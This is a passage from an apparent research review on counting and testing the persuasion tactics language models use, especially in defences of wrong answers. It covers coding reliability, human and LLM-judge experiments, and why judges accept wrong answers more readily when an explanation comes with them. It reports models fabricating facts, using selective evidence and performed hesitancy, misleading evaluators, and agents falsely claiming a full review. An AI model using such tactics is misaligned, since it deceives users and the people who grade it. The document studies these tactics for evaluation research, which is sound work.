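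Some of the category boundaries would make consistent coding difficult. The scheme classifies figures credited to a WHO report as information manipulation, and a supposed endorsement by a Nobel laureate as authority misuse. Both arguments rely on a famous name, so a coder could reasonably count both as appeals to authority. Information manipulation also includes both invented facts and selective true ones, although an evaluator needs different checks to expose them.

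The scheme was built for an experiment on which strategies change people's minds, so it gives categories without prevalence figures. Emotional manipulation, information manipulation and manipulative framing most often appeared together in the original arguments, which is the nearest thing to a count.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a study of conversations about donating to charity, started with 45 strategies and cut them to 41 after a pilot showed that coders could not reliably separate some of them, such as moral appeals and appeals to values. The most common group, which covered norms, morality and values, made up 12.6% of the persuader's turns. Coercive strategies made up 0.2%, but their share would have been higher if the researchers had classed making people feel guilty as coercion instead of as a moral appeal.

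### What the percentage is out of

Suppose a reply has 20 sentences and one of them contains an invented quotation. The tactic's frequency in this one-reply sample is 100% if researchers count replies and 5% if they count sentences.

Published studies count tactics in different units. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports strategies by sentence in three persuasion scenarios, and between 31% and 52% of the sentences contained none. Poungpeth and colleagues counted whole replies and found a technique in nearly every one. Because the units differ, the two results could describe very similar writing.

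### The fullest count for wrong answers

The most detailed figures on defences of wrong answers come from Ajwani and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 Turbo definitions of ten tactics and asked it to name each one it found in an explanation and give an example. All the explanations were defences that GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT had been told to write.

Each cell below gives the percentage of explanations that contained the tactic, for GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT in that order. On the multiple-choice common-sense questions, the models defended a plausible second-best option. The other two columns cover pairs of sentences, as in the pebbles example, and the models had to argue for "neutral".

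| Tactic | Common-sense questions | Right label: entailment | Right label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframing the question | 48 / 57 / 53 | 93 / 95 / 94 | 92 / 94 / 94 |
| Selective evidence | 79 / 69 / 67 | 55 / 48 / 43 | 53 / 67 / 46 |
| Selective presentation of facts | 67 / 72 / 69 | 49 / 48 / 51 | 56 / 37 / 53 |
| Comparison that favours the answer | 90 / 79 / 82 | 37 / 31 / 22 | 33 / 23 / 20 |
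| Confidence manipulation | 38 / 65 / 39 | 78 / 62 / 65 | 62 / 67 / 69 |
| Detailed scenario | 63 / 28 / 32 | 24 / 30 / 20 | 18 / 7 / 12 |
| Logical fallacies | 11 / 28 / 10 | 6 / 10 / 6 | 13 / 17 / 9 |
| Complex inference | 4 / 1 / 4 | 9 / 8 / 5 | 3 / 7 / 3 |
| Appeal to authority | 5 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 1 |
| Analogy | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 1 |

The three models used these tactics at very similar rates. The rates varied more with the type of question than with the model, most clearly for reframing. Across the whole table, selective evidence ranged from 43 to 79% and logical fallacies from 6 to 28%.

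GPT-4 Turbo found an average of 3.1 to 4.1 tactics per explanation, although the prompt for the sentence pairs asked for only three or four lines. The definitions are broad and overlap, so one sentence can get several labels. For example, "selective evidence" and "selective presentation of facts" are nearly the same, and an explanation that leaves out an inconvenient fact could be marked for both.

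The figures for logical fallacies probably understate how often the defences used bad reasoning. On the sentence pairs, "neutral" was wrong and the question supplied the premise, so nearly every defence had to contain a false statement or a step that did not follow. The coder found a fallacy in at most 17% of these defences, presumably because it classified most of the bad reasoning as reframing.

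The prompt's demand for a "definitely correct" answer affected some of the other figures. On the common-sense questions, the prompt also told the models not to admit that other options were possible. A model that wrote "definitely" was therefore partly following instructions, and Ajwani and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may explain the confident tone.

The models are also old, dating from 2023. GPT-4 Turbo comes from the same developer as two of the three models whose responses it coded, which may have made it unusually lenient toward their style or unusually good at recognising it.

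The most serious gap is that nobody counted the same tactics in explanations of right answers, where Ajwani and colleagues suspect models also use them. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and confidence manipulation appears in 65% of its defences of wrong ones. If it also appears in 65% of its explanations of right answers, the chance that an answer is wrong stays at 20% when an evaluator spots the tactic. If it appears in only 20% of those explanations, the chance rises to 45%.

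### The same explanations under a different scheme

Ajwani and colleagues also had their explanations coded with a list of 40 persuasion techniques that other researchers had compiled to study how people persuade models to break safety rules. The results look quite different.

"Framing" now appeared in 33 to 61% of the explanations for common-sense questions, but in no more than 9% of those about sentence pairs, where "reframing the question" had been nearly universal. The two labels have similar names but different definitions. "Encouragement" appeared in 40 to 72% of the explanations about sentence pairs. Since arguments about whether one sentence follows from another seem unlikely to offer encouragement that often, the coder probably forced texts into categories that did not fit.

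The coder also found "false information" in at most 4% of explanations, all of which argued for wrong answers. This low rate may be partly accurate for the common-sense questions, since true statements can support a weak answer. Jones and colleagues, whose questions had objectively right answers, found false statements in 96% of the conversations in which a model argued for a false answer. Appeals to authority were also rare in that study, at 6%.

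### When people disagree about what they see

Researchers normally test a model coder against human coders, but people may disagree with one another. Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people to check 30 replies for the four forms of "machine bullshit". Each person read a definition of one form and decided whether one reply contained it, and ten people judged each combination of reply and form. The researchers then compared their AI judge, o3-mini, with the majority.

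| Form | Agreement among people (alpha) | Replies on which the AI judge matched the majority | The same match, corrected for chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70.0% | 0.41 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83.3% | 0.21 |

Alpha is calculated as:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If people labelled half the replies as paltering, two people answering at random would disagree 50% of the time. An alpha of 0.11 would mean they disagreed about 44.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

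The average of several people's answers is more reliable than one person's answer, because individual errors partly cancel out. A standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of *k* people's answers as *k*α/(1 + (*k* − 1)α). For paltering, averaging ten people's answers gives a reliability of about 0.55. Reaching 0.8, a common standard for good reliability, would take about 33 people per reply for paltering and about 130 for weasel words.

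Training might reduce the number, since these participants each judged a single reply and had no practice. Two expert coders working for Poungpeth and colleagues independently labelled 53 model replies. Their agreement was 0.85 when all decisions were pooled and 0.60 when averaged technique by technique, which suggests they disagreed more about the rarer ones.

For weasel words, the AI judge matched the majority on 25 of 30 replies but got a kappa of only 0.21. Kappa is low when one answer is so common that two coders would often agree by luck. The published figures fit a case in which either the judge or the majority found weasel words in 28 of the replies and the other found them in 25, with both agreeing that 24 replies had weasel words and one did not.

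Liang and colleagues point out that the judge matched the majority in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. But a count also includes the harder cases, where agreement was lower.

In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's verdicts with its reasoning, and between 89 and 96% of individual answers agreed with the judge. Liang and colleagues warn that the reasoning probably influenced people. Participants had barely agreed about weasel words on their own, yet 90% accepted the judge's account of them. That could mean the judge was right and the definition needed explaining, or that evaluators were also persuaded by a model's explanation here.

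Models can agree with each other much more closely, but their ratings may still be unreliable. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric explanations contained, and the models agreed almost perfectly (0.94 out of 1) on which of 41 techniques used the most. The ratings were averaged over many explanations, though, which hides disagreements about single texts, and models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. The ratings also did not predict how badly each technique misled the judges.

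### How coding errors change the result

Suppose a coder marks a tactic in 30% of explanations. If it marks 80% of the explanations that contain the tactic (its *sensitivity*) and leaves unmarked 80% of those that don't (its *specificity*), the true prevalence is only about 17%.

To see why, take 1,000 explanations, of which 167 contain the tactic. The coder marks 80% of those, or about 133. It also wrongly marks 20% of the other 833, or about 167. That makes 300 marked explanations, and more than half of the marks are wrong. In general:

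true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is 0.10/0.60, or 16.7%. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The true prevalence would be 9% if the specificity were 75%, and 23% if it were 85%.

Researchers cannot apply one pair of error rates to every tactic. A coder that correctly labels 80% of the texts that use a tactic and 80% of those that don't would always report a frequency between 20 and 80%, whatever the texts contained. Ajwani and colleagues report 0 to 5% for authority and 92 to 95% for reframing, so the error rates of GPT-4 Turbo, their coder, must have varied between tactics. The reframing figure means that GPT-4 Turbo either caught nearly every real case or marked nearly every text regardless of content. Researchers cannot tell which without checked examples of texts with and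 without reframing.

Validation studies are often too small to supply those examples. For weasel words, the estimate of the judge's specificity would be based on either two or five replies. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, one author checked 210 labels and found 88% correct, which is a useful general check. But the coder found deception in 1% of sentences in one scenario and in none in the other two, so a coder that never used the label would have been right about 99% of the time on the scenario with the most deception.

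Comparisons are more robust to coder error than single figures. Suppose a tactic's true prevalence rises from 10% to 40% after training. The coder in the example would report a rise from 26% to 44%, understating the change but getting its direction right. Likewise, Liang and colleagues could have underestimated the rise in paltering because of coder error. This reasoning assumes that the coder has the same error rates on both sets of texts, but training also changes a model's style, which may affect the coder's judgments.

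### Counting without a request to persuade

Poungpeth and colleagues come closest to a 2026 count of the tactics models use unprompted. A "logical appeal" appeared in 68.9% of replies and framing in 34.3%. The rates varied with the subject. Encouragement, for example, appeared in 19.6% of all replies but 53.1% of those about mental health.

Those figures don't measure how often arguments mislead, because a good answer should usually give a logical reason. Giving one is a tactic only when the reason doesn't support the answer.

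Among 372 popular Reddit comments on the same topics, 63.4% contained at least one technique and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. People relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did. Some of the gap between models and people may come from length, since a longer reply has more room for techniques.

The coder was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models in the study. The researchers chose it after testing 18 combinations of model, prompt and settings against a small set of expert-labelled replies. The combination that scored best on such a small set will probably do somewhat worse on new replies.

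### Habits of style

Counting features of style avoids some of these problems, because a coder can spot a group of three parallel phrases without knowing whether the claim is true. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models. The model texts came from GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results did not differ significantly between these models.

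| Feature | Human experts | Human non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three parallel phrases, per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions, per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Genuine markers of uncertainty or evidence, per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy, per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Texts that end by leaving the question open | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

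"Performed hesitancy" is language that sounds uncertain but leaves out what is uncertain and why, such as a remark that an issue is complex. Models used it twice as often as either group of people. This is the most relevant result for evaluators because such wording can make a weak argument look careful.

The model texts contained 1.9 times as many parallel phrases as the expert texts, partly because they were slightly longer. Per 100 sentences, models used 1.7 times as many (6.8 versus 4.0).

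Bakhshi's combined scores are harder to interpret than the simple counts. One score divides the rate of genuine markers by the rate of performed markers plus 1, and Bakhshi takes a result above 1 to mean that genuine markers outnumber performed ones. But the experts used about five times as many genuine markers as performed ones and still scored only 0.267. The added 1 is much larger than any of the rates in the table, so the rate of performed markers barely affects the score.

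Bakhshi also told the models, but not the human authors, to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks these instructions probably reduced performed hesitancy. They could just as easily have increased it, and they may explain why so many of the texts ended with an open question.

A language model did the coding, and Bakhshi did not formally check its reliability against human coders. The essays also had no right or wrong answers. The results therefore describe how these models tend to write when asked to argue, but don't show that the style makes errors harder to catch.

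In *An Ethical and Rhetorical Framework to Analyze LLM-generated Texts*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2026) object to using models to grade models' writing because this removes people from the evaluation. Instead, they have human experts read the texts closely and sort rhetorical devices by ten functions, such as building trust, creating ambiguity or adding emphasis. They found too much emphasis and too much signposting of structure in model-written essays.

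They base the validity of a reading on the judgment of experts who answer to other experts, and do not require that someone else could reproduce it. That works for defining a tactic or explaining how it affects a reader. For a percentage, a second expert using the same definitions has to get roughly the same number. It would be sensible for experts to write the definitions and label a test set, and for a model to code the rest.

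### What a sound estimate would need

A study of spontaneous tactics should give current models questions with known answers, without asking them to persuade. It should keep every wrong answer, including poorly argued ones, and an equal number of right answers from the same models. The questions answered correctly should be about as hard as those answered incorrectly, or the coder may pick up differences in difficulty.

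Coders should not know which answers are right when they look for confident tone or comparisons between options. They need the sources when they look for invented quotations or omissions, because the text alone rarely reveals either. A model used as a coder should come from a different family than the model that wrote the text.

People would then check a random sample of the texts the coder marked and another of the texts it left unmarked. In the earlier example, they would find the tactic in about 44% of the marked texts and 5% of the unmarked ones. Multiplying each share by the size of its group gives 0.3 × 44% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 17%, without a separate estimate of sensitivity and specificity. Checking around 250 texts in each group would estimate each share to within about six percentage points. But for a tactic as hard to recognise as paltering, each text might need dozens of untrained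 readers or a few well-trained ones.

No 2026 study appears to do all of this. Poungpeth and colleagues studied unprompted replies but had no wrong answers. Jones and colleagues had both right and wrong answers but told the models which to defend. A modest first step would be to have Ajwani's models, or newer ones, explain the right answers to the same questions, then code those explanations the same way.

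A better count already exists for one tactic, falsely claiming a full review. Smyth and colleagues tested agents that had not been told to make this claim, and the false claims could be identified from the logs without a coder's judgment. But the tasks were unusually demanding, so the count does not give the rate in ordinary use.

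## Which tactics win the most approval

A tactic that models use often may not persuade anyone, so researchers have to show similar evaluators different tactics and compare the results to learn which ones work. The experiments that do this seem to disagree. People changed their minds far more after some tactics than after others, but LLM judges accepted wrong answers about as often with a plain explanation as with a deliberately persuasive one.

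### Eight strategies and a truthful control

Yeo and colleagues tested their eight deceptive strategies on 602 people. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote arguments of 250 to 300 words for and against ten claims, such as that sales of cultured meat should be legal. The researchers chose claims on which many people had been neutral in an earlier study, because firm opinions hardly change whatever the message. Each of eight groups of about 60 people read arguments that used a different strategy. A ninth group read arguments that combined three strategies, and a control group read arguments that used only facts.

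Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument about it and rated the claim again. Half of the arguments supported the person's first view and half opposed it. Yeo and colleagues scored each change as:

*S* × *D* × (second rating − first rating)

Here *S* is 1 if the person first agreed with the claim and −1 if they disagreed, and *D* is 1 if the argument supported their view and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who moves from 3 to 5 after reading an argument for the claim scores (−1) × (−1) × 2, or 2. A positive score counts as a success because the person's opinion moved toward the position the argument supported.

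| Strategy | Success when the argument supported the person's view | Success when it opposed the person's view |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | 27.0% | 39.7% |
| Topic manipulation | 27.3% | 39.0% |

Information manipulation, which means inventing facts or leaving some out, did best in both columns. The gap between authority misuse and topic manipulation is too small to mean anything, since each figure comes from about 300 ratings.

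Truthful arguments also change minds, so a strategy's success rate is weak evidence of how much the deception added. Yeo and colleagues compared the strategies with the control by average size of opinion change, not by success rate. They report that, among people whose view the argument opposed, only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation produced significantly larger changes than the control. The 39.7% success rate for authority misuse is therefore not evidence that invented experts persuade better than honest facts.

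The comparison with the control is also safer because two features of the design probably inflate the right-hand column. People who give an extreme rating by chance tend to move back toward the middle when asked again, which counts as a success if the argument opposes their view and a failure if it supports it. Yeo and colleagues also assigned neutral participants to a side according to the argument they read, so some participants counted as "opposed" may have had no view.

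Combining emotional manipulation, information manipulation and loaded framing persuaded readers no more than the best single strategy did. Yeo and colleagues suggest that one strong tactic may produce most of the possible effect, or that using several at once may make readers suspicious. They treat both explanations as guesses because they tested only one combination.

### Who resisted

Self-reported knowledge of the subject was the best protection against opposing arguments, especially those that exploited uncertainty. Trust in AI made no significant difference.

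People who scored high on a short test of reflective thinking resisted loaded framing and changes of subject better than low scorers. In Danry and colleagues' experiment on news headlines, high scorers were not significantly better protected. The two results may be consistent, because a careful reader can spot a change of subject from the text alone but needs outside knowledge to spot an invented fact. People who cared little about a topic were most easily swayed by emotional appeals and loaded framing.

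When participants explained why they had changed their minds, 52.8% said the argument felt like logical reasoning and 49.1% said it gave them a new perspective. Only 34.4% said it felt authoritative. People can be wrong about what persuaded them, but these answers are consistent with the weak result for authority.

The experiment measured opinions on policy, which have no correct answers to check against, and measured them only immediately after reading. A reader whose rating rose from 2 to 3 counted as a success but still opposed the claim. An evaluator who moved that much while grading would still reject the answer.

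### Facts beat stories and values

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment comparing approaches to persuasion that need not involve deception. In it, 76,977 people in the UK each chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions and measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

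A model moved people most, by 10.6 points, when told to provide plenty of facts and evidence. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved them by 8.3 points, and the second-best instruction beat it by 1.37 points. Two popular techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points.

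Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more of these claims also produced more persuasion, about 0.3 points per extra claim. The average correlation was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). The instruction to use facts probably also changed the tone and structure of the replies, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the number of claims.

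Good evidence should persuade people, but the extra facts were often wrong. A model with web access rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation of 0.84).

| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
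| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). His explanation is that a model asked for a huge number of facts runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones.

Selecting replies for persuasiveness similarly reduced accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, then had a chatbot write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the highest-scoring one. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The reward model was trained only on changes in people's opinions, so its scores did not directly favour accuracy.

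### How much a model can write

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested more directly how much volume matters. They told the models to persuade with information, and in one condition restricted them to roughly the length and speed of elite competitive debaters, including world champions. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while an unrestricted model sent about 294 words in less than a second.

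The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. It also removed the model's 4.1-point lead over debaters who had practised against it. People's ratings of how strong the model's arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well the model understood them fell by about 7.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

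The debaters' own results are a weaker test of this explanation. After coaching, they made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 extra per conversation, and their gain of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. At the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would predict a gain of about half a point, too little for this experiment to detect.

Confident wording did not explain the models' advantage over the human persuaders. The models used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges, and adjusting for both did not reduce their advantage. This suggests that adding a word like "clearly" or "definitely" persuades less than adding another apparent fact.

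When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Evaluators usually give a verdict at once, so the immediate effect is more relevant to grading.

### Does lying help?

In one version of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. It was slightly less persuasive than the same model told to use facts, but the difference was not significant. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result provides little evidence about whether invented facts persuade as well as real ones.

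By contrast, in Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, GPT-4o argued less persuasively when it could use only accurate claims.

The two results probably differ because the models had to defend different kinds of positions. A model arguing about tax or transport policy can find real evidence for either side, so inventing more helps it little. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so there was little accurate evidence for them. A model defending a wrong answer usually has the same problem, especially when the question has a definite answer. Fabrication should therefore matter more in defences of wrong answers than the political experiments suggest, although no one has tested this directly.

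### Forty-one techniques, fourteen judges

Cai and colleagues tested persuasion techniques on LLM judges with JUPE, a benchmark published in October 2026. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, and got 96 wrong. The researchers then attached different explanations to the same answers, including the reasoning the model had written with its answer, a plain justification written afterwards, and versions of the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had rewritten using each of 41 persuasion techniques. Forty of the techniques come from an existing list, and the other, "information-dense", is adapted from the 2025 political experiments.

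Fourteen judges saw the image and the question but not the right answer. A plain justification lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and the persuasive versions lowered it by 12.5, so asking for persuasion did not increase the effect.

Individual techniques differed somewhat. In one version of the test, the model could see the image while rewriting the reasoning, and in another it had only the text.

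| Technique | Fall in rejection of wrong answers (rewriter saw the image) | Fall in rejection of wrong answers (rewriter saw only text) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 15.2 points | 14.0 points |
| Evidence-based persuasion | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Information-dense | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| Expert endorsement | 13.9 | 11.6 |
| False information | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Social proof (others agree) | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| Positive emotional appeal | 9.1 | 8.5 |

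Three models rated threats as having the most persuasive rhetoric of all the techniques and the information-dense versions as having the least, yet both had nearly the same effect. The judges also disagreed about which techniques worked. Their agreement was 0.14 in one version and 0.16 in the other, where 1 is perfect, so what fools one judge is a poor predictor of what will fool another.

The average ranking may still partly reflect real differences between techniques. The formula for the reliability of an average, applied earlier to human coders, gives about 0.7 for 14 judges with an agreement of 0.14, and positive emotional appeal came last in both columns. But only about six points separate the best technique from the worst, half the effect of any ordinary explanation.

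Drawing a red box around the object named in a wrong answer reduced rejections more than the extra rhetoric did. In a separate test on finding objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% when Cai and colleagues also drew the box. The box marked the named object correctly, but that object was not the answer to the question.

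### Telling right from wrong, and willingness to accept

Explanations might make judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they might just make judges more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no decisions, measures these two effects separately.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how likely it is to be correct. Right answers tend to give stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two overlap, and the judge accepts any answer whose impression is above a threshold. *Discriminability*, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong answers. The *decision criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *R* is the share of right answers it rejects, then:

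*d*′ = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

*c* = (*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*))/2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. A higher *d*′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A *c* of 0 means the judge favours neither verdict, and a negative *c* means it leans toward accepting.

Without explanations, the judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. The corresponding *z* values are −0.19 and −0.73, so *d*′ is 0.54 and *c* is −0.46. With a plain explanation, they rejected 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones. The *z* values are then −0.53 and −1.15, so *d*′ is 0.61 and *c* is −0.84.

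With an explanation, the judges were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they caught fewer errors, entirely because their threshold for accepting an answer dropped. If the threshold had stayed at −0.46 while *d*′ rose to 0.61, they would have rejected about 44% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones, a small improvement on both.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
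|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.62 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive versions | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

The values of *d*′ and *c* in the table are calculated from the average rejection rates. Cai and colleagues instead calculated them for each judge first and got similar changes for a plain justification, with *c* falling by 0.39 and *d*′ rising by 0.04. The uncertainty interval for the change in *d*′ includes zero, so explanations may not have improved the judges' discrimination.

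The last two rows come from control tests. The empty text talked about "key visual elements" and "careful examination" but mentioned nothing in the image, and it made judges slightly stricter. Reasoning from an unrelated question made them much stricter. To make judges more lenient, the text had to support the particular answer they were judging, whether or not that support was sound.

Explanations misled some judges but helped GPT-5.6 Luna on these questions. It rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and 38.5% with a plain one, while rejecting fewer right answers. However, it became more lenient on the photographs. Open models were affected much more than proprietary ones, and their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average.

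Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasion. On a set of 70 easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly, but persuasive explanations cut their rejection rate for deliberately wrong answers from about 84% to 77%.

The problem is mostly that judges have a low threshold for accepting answers, so an obvious remedy is to tell them to be conservative. That instruction worked better than the other four that Cai and colleagues tried. But it raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0, so developers have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

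### Why one experiment finds a ranking and another does not

The experiments differed in who judged, what they judged and what counted as success. They also gave the writer different amounts of freedom.

| Experiment | Evaluators | Measure of success | What the writer could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues | 602 people | Any shift in a policy opinion | Facts, framing and argument | Two strategies clearly ahead |
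| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 people | Average shift in a political opinion | Facts, approach and number of claims | Facts ahead, by about 2 points |
| Cai and colleagues | 14 LLM judges | Accepting a wrong answer | Mostly wording | Techniques similar, judges disagree |

The most important difference is probably how much freedom the writer had. In JUPE, GPT-5.4 mini had to keep the original evidence, invent no visual details and use 80 to 100 words. These limits kept the comparison fair but excluded most of what worked on people. A model could not invent a convincing study, as in the first experiment, or win through sheer volume, as in the political ones. The "false information" technique had to work without false details about the image, which may be why it performed below average.

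The results are consistent if a tactic wins a lot of approval when it makes an answer seem to have more evidence, and little when it only rewords the same evidence. For example, the sentences that Hwang and colleagues added to wrong maths solutions contained no evidence about the maths, and they usually changed LLM judges' scores by only a few percent.

Which tactics win the most approval also depends on the task. Uncertainty exploitation moves the argument to future outcomes that nobody can check, which is easy on policy questions but very hard on a question about which line on a chart is second from the bottom. Rankings of tactics from opinion experiments should therefore apply better to open-ended answers, such as business advice, than to sums or programs.

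The most effective tactic can depend on the outcome measured, even with the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations packed with information shifted attitudes but were less effective at getting people to take political action. In their test of charitable giving, Claude Opus 4.6 explained what a donation would achieve and raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat, out of a possible £1. Professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more. The researchers tested no other strategy on the model, so the result does not show that facts were the best way to ask.

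Differences between people and LLM judges are the hardest to assess because no experiment gave both the same arguments. People's resistance depended heavily on how much they knew, and the judges in JUPE were also harder to mislead on questions they could answer. If tactics are ranked using people who know little about a topic, the gaps between them may therefore shrink, or their order may change, among experts.

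An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take questions with known answers and write four defences of each wrong answer, all the same length: a plain explanation, the same evidence in more persuasive language, a version with extra true but irrelevant facts, and a version with invented facts. People and LLM judges would grade all four, along with matching explanations of right answers. If evidence matters more than wording, judges should accept wrong answers much more often with the last two versions than with the first two. Keeping the length fixed would also show whether facts persuade by their content or only by making an answer longer.
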